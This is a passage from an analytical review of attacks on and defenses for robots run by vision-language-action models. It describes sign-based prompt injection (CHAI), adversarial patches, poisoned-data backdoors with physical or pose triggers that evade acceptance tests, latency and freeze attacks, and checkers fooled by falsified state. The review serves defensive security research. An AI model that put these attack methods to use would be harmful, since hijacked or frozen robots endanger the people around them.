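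| Middleware, network and cloud | An intruder changes a command | An intruder blocks a command | An intruder copies login details | Message timing shows when nobody is home | A delayed stop command lets the arm hit someone |
| Other robots | A false report sends it to the wrong room | Endless requests keep it busy | Another robot passes on the shared map | Another robot passes on footage of a guest | A false all-clear starts it moving beside a child |
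| Motors and stop function | Forged orders move the arm | A false stop signal holds it still | Motor noise reveals a confidential task | Motor noise reveals a person's care routine | A disabled stop button leaves the arm moving |

The cells on motor noise are based on work by Shah and colleagues. Gong and colleagues report that Shah's team used nearby smartphones' microphones to identify a robot's movements and reconstruct its sequence of tasks.

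### Two cases that are easy to misclassify

Liu and colleagues provide twelve questions to ask in order when an attack seems to fit several entry points. The first "yes" decides the entry point. The questions start with whether somebody wrote malicious influence into the training or the components, move on to the user's channel, and end with the motors and stop functions.

A written card in a room and an image with altered pixels are hard to classify by entry point because both reach the robot through its camera. If the robot reads the card correctly and obeys it, the camera has worked properly, and the mistake is treating the card as a source of authorized instructions. If the attacker alters the pixels or shines a light into the lens, the image itself is unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore assign the card to readable objects and the altered image to sensors.

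Defending against the card requires software that tracks where text came from and limits what that source may change, while defending against altered pixels requires vision that stays accurate when the image is distorted. Gong and colleagues group deceptive signs and printed patches under "visual manipulation." A developer who relied on that label alone might install a better image encoder, which would read the card even more reliably and leave the robot exposed to it.

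Printed patches are harder to classify than Liu and colleagues suggest. They treat patches as attacks on the sensors because the raw image is the first thing to become distorted. But a camera records a patch on a cupboard door as accurately as it records a card with words on it. A person and the model would agree about the words on the card, while only the model would mistake the patch for a glass. Whether the person and the model agree is probably a better test for classifying these attacks than whether the sensor is working.

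In the other hard case, someone poisons a model during training and an object later triggers the harmful behavior. Suppose a supplier trains a VLA to behave normally until a yellow mug appears, and then to drop whatever it is holding. Months after the sale, somebody puts such a mug on the kitchen table. The household can see the mug but not the training, so it may well blame the camera.

Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the entry point is the supply chain, because the answer to their first question is yes. They record the mug separately as the trigger. GoBA (2025) is a backdoor attack on VLAs that follows this pattern, with physical objects as triggers. A better camera would not help, because the image of the mug is correct. Ordinary acceptance tests may not help either, because attackers design these backdoors to preserve the clean success rate, the share of tasks the system completes when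 it is not under attack. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the origin of the training data and the integrity of the model files, and searching for triggers. Recording the trigger still helps the household, which can make the kitchen safer right away by removing the mug.

### What 119 records can show

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defenses up to August 15, 2026. Of the attack records, 30 date from 2026 and 21 from 2025. VLAs are the target in 25 attack records and LLMs in 14. One record can cover several entry points, so the columns below add up to more than 58 and 61.

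| Layer | Entry point | Attack records | Defense records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and components | 16 | 12 |
| Information input | Owner's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Information input | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Information input | Readable objects | 10 | 5 |
| Information input | Sensors and perception | 29 | 20 |
| Information input | World state | 4 | 8 |
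| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Action interface | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and cloud | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | Motors, stop functions and resources | 5 | 18 |

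Perception and action interfaces each appear in half of the attack records, while three-quarters of the defenses cover the action interface. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engineers who do not fully trust the model and so add a final check just before the robot moves. Such a check can block a dangerous motion, but it may miss the poisoned memory that caused it, so the robot could plan the same motion again.

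These figures measure research attention, not risk, as Liu and colleagues emphasize. VLAs are a popular subject, and researchers can build measurable tests of images and actions fairly easily. Liu and colleagues also concentrated on systems with foundation models and deliberately left out most conventional robot security, so the six attack records on middleware don't show how much researchers know about attacks on robot networks, let alone how often intruders use those networks.

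The totals also combine entry points with propagation paths, because the survey's appendix lists every code for an attack without marking which one is the entry. Of the 29 attacks that involve the action interface, 28 also have a code for an earlier stage, and the remaining one has the code for the network. By the first-boundary rule, most of them very likely began elsewhere and only passed through the action interface. Eight of the 29 perception records also have the code for readable objects, which applies when the robot reads the scene correctly. The two peaks are better evidence of which parts of a robot the attacks affect than of where attackers get in.

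Readers also cannot use the appendix to count attacks by objective. Liu and colleagues code each attack's security objective, but the published table has no column for it, and the survey gives no totals by objective. They acknowledge that they concentrate on integrity and physical safety.

### Weak points in the scheme

Liu and colleagues name their twelfth entry point "execution control and availability." Availability is an objective, and they argue elsewhere in their survey that objectives and entry points must stay separate. The name makes the two easy to confuse. They discuss FreezeVLA under this heading although the attack starts with an image, and all five attacks with this code also have at least one other code. A reader could mistake five for the number of attacks on availability, but an attacker could stop the household robot from any row of the grid.

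The scheme needs a twelfth entry point because an attacker can act on the stop function or on the computer's processing time. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chronos, an attack that interferes with the timing of perception and control. The attack showed that even a program without special privileges could make drones and autonomous vehicles lose control. This entry point could be called "execution control and computing resources", which names what the attacker acts on rather than the resulting loss.

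VLAs cause a different problem because they may turn an image into movement without exposing the reasoning, plans and action interface that Liu and colleagues separate. In TRAP (2026), a printed patch corrupts a VLA's reasoning. Liu and colleagues treat the camera input as the entry point and the reasoning as an internal target, which is consistent with their rule. Yet they also count reasoning as the entry point whenever an attacker directly targets it. Whatever an attacker targets, his entry point depends on what he can reach, and someone who has only a printer can reach the model's internal values only through the camera. It would be more consistent to count reasoning as an entry point only if the attacker can change it inside the running system. Liu and colleagues themselves worry that this category could become a catch-all.

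The rule also fits theft poorly. Liu and colleagues define an entry point as a place where an attacker makes information untrustworthy, but a stranger who copies the kitchen video leaves it accurate. VLALeaks (2026) tests whether an outsider can work out which examples a VLA learned from. Liu and colleagues assign it to the supply chain, which they define by malicious influence that someone adds to a model or component before deployment, but VLALeaks adds nothing. An eavesdropper who records motor noise on a phone crosses no boundary inside the robot. The definition could cover these cases if it referred to the first place where an attacker gains unauthorized influence or information.

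Even the order of the twelve questions can conflict with the rule. If an intruder on the home network sends forged joint positions, the entry point is the network. But the question about joint positions comes before the one about networks, so following the list would put the attack under the world state. Liu and colleagues' table seems to follow the rule rather than the list. For *From Prompts to Motors* (2025), in which an attacker manipulates messages in transit, the table gives middleware first and the action interface second.

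### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Gong and colleagues' June 2026 survey divides the subject into four layers: the foundation model; the robot's own pipeline from perception to execution; the supporting ecosystem of networks, cloud services and suppliers; and governance. It assigns each of 96 papers to the layer that introduces the risk or the remedy. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule, but they look for the attacker's first point of contact rather than the weakness, so the two rules can classify the same attack differently. For example, CHAI (2025) uses misleading signs to take over a robot's decisions. Gong and colleagues put it in the model layer, while Liu and colleagues start from the sign. Classifying it by the model is more useful to a developer deciding what to retrain, and classifying it by the sign is more useful to someone securing a building.

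The four layers also cover harm without an intruder, because the governance layer includes recording and reusing data without clear consent. An example is the support worker who put a visitor's illness in a marketing file. His action fits none of the twelve entry points, because he had permission to see the video.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) organizes more than 500 papers by what a machine can do. Its layers start with perception, then add cognition, planning, action and interaction, and finally agentic systems, which have memory and can use tools. A face-recognition door lock only perceives, so an attacker can only deceive its perception. A talking museum guide also exposes its reasoning, and a self-driving car exposes its route planning too. This classification helps a buyer see which risks come with each added ability. It is less helpful for identifying entry points,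 because its summary table puts jailbreaks under planning, even though the prompt may arrive through the user's channel, and has no row for middleware. Many of the 500 papers concern AI outside robots, so the total is not comparable with Liu and colleagues' 58.

An older division separates causes outside the robot from causes inside it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, call these exogenous and endogenous, and add a mixed class for cases where one makes the other worse. A cyberattack that exploits a software flaw falls into the mixed class, as would most successful attacks, since an outsider nearly always needs some weakness inside the robot. The division is more useful for accidents, where it can separate a worn joint from a sudden change in the weather.

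Ma and colleagues, writing in February 2026, doubt that flaws in the models and flaws in the physical machinery can together explain why these robots fail. In their view, many failures arise from the way the parts fit together, even when every part works as designed and nobody is attacking. They describe a robot as three layers that each optimize something different:

$$g^* \in \arg\max_g U_{\text{sem}}(g \mid x), \quad \tau^* \in \arg\min_\tau J_{\text{plan}}(\tau \mid g^*, \hat{s}), \quad u^* \in \arg\min_u J_{\text{ctrl}}(u \mid \tau^*, \hat{s})$$

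The top layer picks the goal *g* that best fits the instruction and context *x*. The planner then finds the optimal path *τ* to that goal, given the estimated state *ŝ*, and the controller chooses the optimal motor inputs *u* for following the path. When the owner asks the household robot to bring her tea quickly, the top layer chooses the right cup, the planner finds the shortest route, which runs past a child on the sofa, and the controller follows it precisely. The child stands up and the tea spills. The top layer gave the planner a destination but did not pass on that the tea was hot, and the lower layers could not recover that information.

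An attacker could exploit such a gap without falsifying any information. Gong and colleagues describe AdvGrasp, an attack that changes an object's shape so that a robot cannot lift or hold it as securely. The robot can still drop the object even when the camera shows it accurately. None of the twelve entry points fits this attack well, since the "readable objects" entry point covers things like signs, labels and screens.

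Ma and colleagues rely on benchmarks and examples rather than accident counts, so they make a good case that such failures happen but not that they are the most common kind. Their argument is compatible with Liu and colleagues' four-part description, but it implies a limit on how well the first three parts can predict the fourth. If an attacker alters a command so that the gripper opens two seconds early, the result may be harmless over a table but dangerous at the top of the stairs. The record of an attack should therefore include the robot's physical situation at the time.

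## How is integrity tested?

Integrity covers the robot's instructions, facts, model and actions. To test it, researchers have to try to compromise each one separately.

### Four claims about one errand

One integrity claim is that an instruction came from someone authorized to give it. Testers can check this by putting an instruction where no authorized person would leave one, such as on a hallway sign, and counting how often the robot acts on it.

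Integrity also requires the robot's information about the world to be correct. To test this, the tester needs a second measurement that the attacker cannot tamper with. A simulator provides one automatically, because the program that renders a kitchen already stores the position of every glass. In a real kitchen, the tester needs a tape measure or a camera that isn't part of the robot.

The tester must also check that the robot is running the intended model. A valid signature shows that the model has not changed since the maker signed it, but the model could already have been harmful, so the tester has to run it and look for hidden behavior.

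Finally, the robot must carry out the action that was authorized. The tester can compare the planner's commands with what the motors did, which would reveal a command that someone replaced before it reached the motors.

An attack can violate one integrity claim without affecting the other three. For example, a robot that follows instructions on a sign put up by a stranger may still pass every check on its facts, model and actions.

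### Failed tasks and hijacked tasks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which an attack meets a stated success condition. The condition varies from paper to paper. An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the robot reaches a goal the attacker chose. If an attacker wants the robot to unlock the back door and it instead drops the glass it was carrying for its owner, the attack counts as a success only under the untargeted standard.

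Untargeted attacks generally succeed more easily than targeted ones because a robot can fail in many ways. Their success is weaker evidence that the attacker has any control over the robot, but the failure can still be dangerous, depending on what the robot was carrying.

Neither number means much without the clean success rate. Figure's robots, for example, completed 56% of their household trials with nobody attacking them. If an attack brought such a robot down to 40%, a paper could report an untargeted ASR of 60%, but 44 of those 60 points would be failures that happen anyway. The attack's own contribution is the difference:

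$$\Delta = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}} = 0.56 - 0.40 = 0.16$$

Tests of targeted attacks also need a baseline for how often the robot reaches the attacker's goal by accident. They need the clean success rate as well, because an unskilled robot can have a low ASR without being secure. For example, a robot that can barely turn a key will rarely unlock a door for an attacker.

### From a hijacked plan to an unlocked door

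For robots that write out a plan, researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) at two points. Planning-stage ASR is the share of trials in which the plan contains the attacker's goal. Execution-stage ASR is the share in which the world ends up in the state the attacker wanted.

Take an invented test in which a sign in the kitchen is meant to get the back door unlocked. In 100 trials, 60 plans include unlocking the door, and in 24 trials the door is unlocked at the end:

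$$\text{ASR}_{\text{plan}} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{exec}} = \frac{24}{100} = 0.24$$

It is tempting to divide 0.24 by 0.60 and conclude that a hijacked plan has a 40% chance of succeeding. But that probability is

$$P(\text{unlocked} \mid \text{hijacked plan}) = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{60}$$

where *N* counts only the trials with both a hijacked plan and an unlocked door. Some of the 24 doors may have come open in other trials, for example because the arm knocked the latch while reaching for something else. If 18 of the 24 followed a hijacked plan, the probability is 18/60, or 0.30. The totals show only that it is no higher than 0.40. To find the actual value, researchers have to record the plan and the outcome of each trial together.

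The gap between 0.60 and 0.24 may not be due to protection. If the robot manages this lock in only 40% of trials when its owner asks, clumsiness could explain the whole gap, and a better gripper would close it without any change in the attack. Jailbreak studies need the same care because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model's agreement to a harmful request does not show what the robot then does.

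A VLA that never writes out a plan has no planning-stage ASR. Researchers can only compare its movements or look at the final state.

### Signs that redirect a vehicle

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about instructions by showing readable signs to vehicles guided by a vision-language model. The attacker could place text in front of the camera but could not touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker could also query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but not its parameters. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, both from 2024.

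The attacks were targeted, and an attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. In one task a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. In another, a drone searched for a particular police car, and in the third a car had to choose its next maneuver. These are the results on images that the team had not used to design the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
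|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Police car search | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| Driving | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |

The columns without a sign provide a baseline for the others. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in about half of the driving trials with a sign, but also in a third of those without one, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign, so almost all of its rate is due to the attack. It was the more vulnerable model in every task, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text.

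The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car whose path was blocked by a second vehicle, so the correct answer was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4.28% of cases. The rate rose to 87.76% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.50% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rate was 17.40% without a sign, 54.29% with a sign on the vehicle, and 42.14% with a sign beside the path.

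The researchers scored the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, so these are planning-stage rates, not collision counts. A separate simulator test came closer to the execution stage. It was closed-loop, meaning that each action changed what the drone sensed next. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. Burbano and colleagues do not report the number of runs, and they replayed the same flight path each time, so the result is weak evidence of how the drone would behave on other approaches to the roof.

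### Patches that make a robot arm fail

A printed patch corrupts the robot's visual input without changing its instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu et al., 2025) tests whether a patch designed on one VLA also disrupts others. The attacker had full access to a public model, OpenVLA-7B, but none to the target models.

The attacks were untargeted and ran in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each condition covered four groups of ten tasks, with ten attempts at each task, for a total of 400 attempts. The patch covered about 5% of the image and was placed where it would not hide any object the robot needed.

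The patch cut the average success rate of a close relative of OpenVLA from 98.25% to 5.75%. A patch developed on real-world footage instead of simulated scenes cut it to 40.25%. The paper labels the second result "physical," but the tests still ran in simulation, so the label appears to describe where the training images came from.

The patch was much weaker against π0, a VLA with a different architecture and different training data. Task success fell from 92.0% to 86.0%, or to 83.5% with the patch from real-world footage. With one of the older patches, π0 scored 93.5%, slightly above its rate without a patch, so a difference of a point or two in these tests is not meaningful. The results are better evidence of a risk to families of related models than of a risk to VLAs in general.

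Lu and colleagues also tested a patch of random noise as a control. It lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, while their patch, designed with full access to the model, lowered it to 0.5%. Covering part of the picture therefore explains little of the effect.

A real robot attempted three tasks three times each with the patch in view and failed every time. The paper presents this as a qualitative result, which is appropriate because nine failures in nine trials, if independent, are still compatible at the usual 95% level with a true success rate of up to 28%. The paper also doesn't report that robot's success rate without the patch.

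### How small errors grow

A patch that causes only a small error can still disrupt a long task. Liu and colleagues note that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow as the task continues. For example, if the arm drifts a millimeter to the left, the next image shows the glass from a slightly unfamiliar angle, and the model may choose a slightly worse movement.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let *e* be the arm's distance from its proper path, *d* the error that the attack adds at every step, and *λ* the share of the old error that survives to the next step:

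$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + d, \qquad e_n = d\,\frac{\lambda^n - 1}{\lambda - 1} \quad (\lambda \neq 1,\ e_0 = 0)$$

Suppose the attack adds 1 millimeter of error per step (*d* = 1) for 50 steps. If the robot corrects a tenth of its accumulated error at each step (*λ* = 0.9), it ends up about 10 millimeters off and may still grasp the glass. If it corrects nothing (*λ* = 1), it ends up 50 millimeters off. If each error makes the next movement 5% worse (*λ* = 1.05), it ends up about 209 millimeters off and may hit whatever stands beside the glass. Comparing actions on single images measures *d* but not *λ*, so integrity claims about movement need closed-loop tests.

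Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used the patch from real-world footage on models trained separately for each group of tasks, success on the longest tasks fell from 94% to 27%. In the other three groups, it fell from 98% to between 69% and 76%. The longest tasks also combine more varied objects and layouts, so length may not fully explain the difference.

Feedback can also help a robot resist attacks. Lu and colleagues suggest that smoothing and mechanical slack in a real arm reduce the effect of a bad decision, which would make attacks harder than in simulation.

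### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a data-poisoning attack triggered by the robot arm's starting position. The attacker knows nothing about the model but can add poisoned examples to the data that a company uses to adapt the model to its robot. Someone must later set the arm to the chosen position. The paper suggests a maintenance technician, who would have an ordinary reason to move the joints.

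One attack was tested on five models, including OpenVLA and π0, in five real-world tasks with an SO101 arm. The reported results are an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90% and no loss of performance on clean tasks. The attack is untargeted, so it counts as successful if, for instance, the arm drops an object or misses the bin.

The attack works through the robot's state but does not falsify it. The joint readings are accurate, so a tester who checked them against the arm would find nothing wrong. The attack instead violates the integrity claim about the model. Few attacks in Liu and colleagues' collection feed a robot false facts about its own position or grip.

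In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker controls the training process, as a company that trains models for other firms would. The experiments ran in simulation, mostly on versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, and the trigger was a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick. Without the trigger, the tampered models completed between 93.3% and 100% of tasks, never more than five percentage points below the untampered ones. With the trigger in view, they completed between 0% and 5%. The untampered models completed at least 93.3% with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone did not cause the failures.

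The success measure in *BadVLA* combines both requirements of a backdoor:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here *S* is the tampered model's success rate and *Ŝ* is the untampered model's, each with or without the trigger. The tampered model failed all of LIBERO's long tasks with the pixel block and completed 95.0% of them without it. The untampered model completed 96.7%. The ASR is therefore 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

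Two simpler poisoning methods in the same experiment ruined the models, which then failed every task with or without the trigger. Under a plain count of failures, both methods would have scored as complete successes. Under this formula they score zero, because it includes the clean term.

The drawback of a combined score is that it doesn't show whether a low value comes from the trigger failing or from lower success without the trigger. In a test with a different VLA, the formula gave 87.5% for picking up a soda can, even though the trigger worked every time, because clean success had fallen from 80% to 70%. Papers that use a combined score should also report its components, as *BadVLA* does.

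These results are a problem for anyone who accepts a model because it performs well. The published LIBERO rates differ by multiples of about 1.7 percentage points, which would fit 60 trials per group of tasks. If so, the largest loss of clean performance is three extra failures in 60 trials, which a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

More testing of the same kind helps only slowly. If a trigger appears in a fraction *q* of test scenes, the chance that *n* independent scenes all miss it is

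$$(1 - q)^n$$

If the trigger is a mug that appears in one scene in a thousand, 500 tests have a 61% chance of missing it. A trigger based on the robot's starting position is even harder to find by chance, because testers normally start every trial from the same position. An arm with six joints has a million possible starting positions, even with only ten settings per joint.

Attempts to remove these backdoors have had little success. Compressing images or adding noise to them did not stop the attack in *BadVLA*. Guo and colleagues report that their backdoor survived image compression and fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of a network and retrains the rest. Its survival under compression is unsurprising because the trigger is not in the image.

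### Putting the results side by side

The four studies use "success" in different senses, and their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Where the test ran | What counts as success | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o | A sign in view | Photographs from a robotic car | The model answers "proceed" | 4.28% give that answer | 87.76% to 92.50% give it |
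| Lu and colleagues, relative of OpenVLA | A patch in view | Simulation, 400 attempts | The task fails | 98.25% of tasks completed | 5.75% completed |
| Guo and colleagues | Some training data and the arm's starting position | Real arm, five tasks | The task fails | Performance preserved | ASR over 90% |
| *BadVLA*, OpenVLA | The training process | Simulation | The task fails only with the trigger | 93.3% to 100% completed | 0% to 5% completed |

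The *AttackVLA* benchmark (2025) addresses part of this problem by testing adversarial attacks, such as patches, and backdoors in one framework, both in simulation and on physical robots. Using the same robot and tasks removes several differences between tests, but readers still have to check whether each attack was targeted. *AttackVLA* reports that earlier backdoors on VLAs mainly caused untargeted failures or made the robot stay still, which is an attack on availability. Such backdoors show that an attacker can disrupt a robot's work, but they don't show that the attacker can steer its arm to a chosen place.

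### Tracking where information came from

Provenance tracking addresses the claim about instructions by labeling information with its source and limiting what that source may influence. Text on a wall could then help the household robot identify a room, but could not make it start an errand or unlock a door.

Burbano and colleagues object that authenticating instructions works only in closed settings, such as a household that can list the people whose orders count. A self-driving car on a public street has to respond to a sign held up by an unfamiliar road worker. They argue that a robot must instead judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and mission. This aim is sensible but hard to test, because it requires the same judgment that their signs defeated.

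Labels also have to cover descriptions, not only commands. A rule that ignores commands from signs would still let through a sign that describes a roof as safe, so the software would need another rule that text alone cannot establish that something is safe. Provenance tracking does not stop patches, because the model misreads the scene even though the label "from the camera" is correct.

Vision-language-action models combine the image and the instruction in one computation, so a label attached to the input doesn't automatically carry over to the resulting movement. Engineers can restrict what enters and leaves the model, but they cannot easily establish which input caused a particular action.

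### Checking plans and actions

A plan checker compares each plan with a set of rules before the robot moves. In one of Burbano and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o's written explanation included both the risk of a collision if the car moved forward and the sign as a reason to proceed. A separate checker with a rule against driving toward an obstacle could have used that explanation to stop the car.

The main objection is that the checker may rely on the same false facts as the planner. Let *C*(*p*, *s*) equal 1 if plan *p* obeys the rules in state *s*. The checker doesn't have the true state, only the estimate *ŝ*, so it approves a harmful plan whenever

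$$C(p, \hat{s}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(p, s) = 0$$

If an attacker has marked a hot stove as cold, a plan to set a plastic bowl on it breaks no rule that the checker can apply. Making the rules stricter or proving them mathematically does not help, because the checker is applying them to false facts.

A checker can miss many more harmful plans when it relies on the same falsified information as the planner. Suppose an attack produces 60 harmful plans in 100 trials, and the checker misses 10% of harmful plans when its own information is sound. Six harmful plans get through in that case, but all 60 may get through if the checker reads the falsified state. A defense test that gives the checker perfect information from the simulator measures only the first case, so it may make the defense look ten times better than it would be in a real kitchen.

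The remedy is evidence that the attacker has to falsify separately, such as readings from a temperature sensor on the gripper. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) applies this idea to patches by comparing the camera's view with the robot's readings of its own body. It found that some patches, including Lu and colleagues' design, make the model's vision register something like a robot at the patch's location. If the joint readings show that no part of the arm is there, the software can flag the image as suspect. An attacker who can also forge the joint readings would defeat the comparison, and a patch that resembles something other than a robot might defeat it too.

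The last checks are on actions, just before commands reach the motors. A cryptographic check can confirm that a command came from the robot's own controller and that nobody altered it on the way. It will also approve every bad command from a deceived or poisoned model, since the controller did send it. Limits on speed, force and reach can stop some of these commands, but they are unlikely to stop an arm that moves gently, within its permitted space, to the wrong cupboard.

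Little time is available for checks at this stage, and Liu and colleagues identify a conflict between real-time control and thorough checks on meaning. One workable approach is to check a plan's purpose once, before the robot moves, and check simple physical limits on every command.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a test of a defense should measure more than its detection rate. If one errand in 10,000 is under attack and a checker wrongly blocks 1% of normal errands, the owner will see about 100 false alarms for each real attack and may well switch the checker off. A fair test therefore reports the success rate on normal errands with the defense running and the delay the defense adds. It also includes an attacker who knows about the defense.

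## How is availability tested?

A household robot may fail to bring its owner a glass of water for several reasons. It may have frozen in the hallway, or be moving so slowly that she has already fetched the glass herself. It may have heard a shouted warning and refused to continue. Or an intruder may have changed the password, so that the robot works perfectly for the intruder but the owner can neither direct nor stop it.

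All four are losses of availability, but a test for one can miss the others. Checking only that the robot eventually answers will miss a slow robot. Timing the answers will miss a robot that refuses promptly, and counting completed errands will miss one that completes them for the intruder. To test for lost control, a tester has to press stop on the owner's phone during the attack and time how long the arm keeps moving.

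### Why uptime misleads

Suppose an attack freezes the robot for 10 seconds, ten times in an hour. The robot is out of action for 100 of 3,600 seconds, so its uptime is

$$1 - \frac{100}{3600} \approx 0.972$$

or 97.2%. If the robot hands its owner ten objects in that hour and every freeze begins as she reaches for one, the attack has ruined every handover. Attackers can choose their moment, and an average over time hides that choice.

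It is better to count requests than seconds. The deadline-miss rate is the share of requests that the robot answers later than the task allows. In a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, recommend reporting the increase in this rate,

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{attack}} - p_{\text{clean}}$$

and not the ratio of the two rates, because a well-built system misses almost no deadlines normally. An attack that raises misses from 0.1% to 2% multiplies them by 20, while one that raises them from 10% to 60% multiplies them by only six. The owner would notice the second attack far more.

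The survey also recommends recording how late the answers were, the longest run of misses, and how long the system took to recover. The longest run matters because ten late commands in a row can leave the arm without a command to follow, while ten spread over an hour may do no harm.

| Measure | What it counts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline-miss rate | Responses that arrive after the task's deadline | Treats a late answer as a failure |
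| Freeze rate | Trials in which the robot stops acting before its task is finished | Separates standing still from moving wrongly |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the attack to normal service | Shows whether a one-second attack costs a second or an hour |
| False-stop rate | Stops in trials that contain no hazard | Measures refusals that nobody needed |
| Hazard-response rate | Real hazards to which the robot responds | Exposes a robot that avoids false stops by ignoring all warnings |

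### Attacks that add computation

Gu and colleagues reserve the term "latency attack" for attacks that make a model use more time, energy or computation. The model's answer may stay the same. The attacker's input typically gives one stage of the software far more to process than an ordinary input of the same size. A vision system might have to sort through thousands of objects that don't exist, or a language model might write pages of reasoning about a simple choice. A filter that counts incoming messages may not detect the attack, since one picture can be enough to carry it out.

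Slowing one stage does not slow the whole robot by the same factor. Let *T* be the normal response time, *f* the share of it that the attacked stage takes, and *A* the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another, the whole response slows by

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

and the robot misses its deadline *D* only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

Suppose the household robot normally starts moving 4 seconds after a request, its planner takes 2 of those seconds, and its owner will wait 10 seconds. The attacker then has to make the planner take more than 8 seconds, over four times as long as usual.

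Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, measured slowdowns of about this size. They placed a printed sign in view of a small robotic vehicle's camera and timed three openly available vision-language models. The sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74, Qwen3-VL by 2.06 and Gemma3 by 2.03. In the household example, a planner slowed as much as Kimi-VL would bring the total to about 11.5 seconds and miss the deadline. A planner slowed as much as either of the other two would bring it to about 6 seconds, which is within the deadline.

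Random text had almost no effect in a related test on stored images, so the delay did not come simply from having text to read. The slowdown depends heavily on the images and on how the tester averages the results. Gemma3 slowed by at most 6.96 times in a test on 3,000 road scenes and by 16.75 times in another on 100. Han and colleagues timed the models' answers, not braking or steering, so their results do not show how the delay would affect a moving vehicle.

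*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how delay affects physical tasks by simulating delays without an attacker. The VLAs tested almost always succeed when nothing in the scene moves. With targets moving at 10 centimeters a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves only 1 centimeter, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another.

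One reason is that the robot acts on old images. If it pauses while the model computes and then carries out *H* actions from one image, the average age of the image behind each action is

$$\frac{H - 1}{2} + L$$

where *L* is the model's delay and everything is in control steps. For five actions of 50 milliseconds each, the average age is 100 milliseconds with no delay. If an attack stretched the delay to half a second, the average age would be 600 milliseconds, and a target moving at 10 centimeters a second would be 6 centimeters from where the image showed it.

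Wen and colleagues also point out that objects stay still in popular benchmarks, including LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks used for many of the integrity results. A slow model therefore takes longer to finish but can succeed just as often, so a latency attack could leave LIBERO success rates unchanged.

The most direct defense is to limit how much work enters a computationally demanding stage. Gu and colleagues describe TrackShield, which limits how many objects a vision system tries to follow at once. Its developers tested it against SlowTrack, a 2024 attack on driving software. TrackShield reduced the share of images that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7% and added about 1 millisecond of processing time per image. It did not restore tracking accuracy, so the car would get its results on time, but some could be wrong. Limiting a planner's reasoning has a similar drawback,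 because the limit can stop the planner before it finishes a plan that really is difficult.

An attack on someone else's device can also affect a home robot that uses a cloud planner. In GateDrain, another attack in the survey, altered images made devices send more of their work to a shared server. Demand on the server rose by a factor of only 2.16, but in a simulated server already close to capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew more than tenfold. A manufacturer that tests one robot on an otherwise idle server would not see this slowdown.

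### Freezing a robot without slowing its model

A time limit cannot stop an attack in which the model answers promptly and the answer is to do nothing. Gu and colleagues call this denial of action and distinguish it from latency attacks. Their main example is *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

*FreezeVLA* alters the camera image to freeze the robot, by making the VLA output whatever it uses to end a sequence of actions or to do nothing. The attacker knows the model's parameters but not what the user will ask for, and an image that freezes the robot for one instruction may fail for another. The method therefore alternates between searching for wordings of the instruction under which the model would keep acting and adjusting the image until the model freezes even for those. No pixel may change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

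Wang and colleagues tested three VLAs on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table gives the average freeze rate for each model.

| Model | Random noise | Image made for one instruction | Image made for many instructions | *FreezeVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

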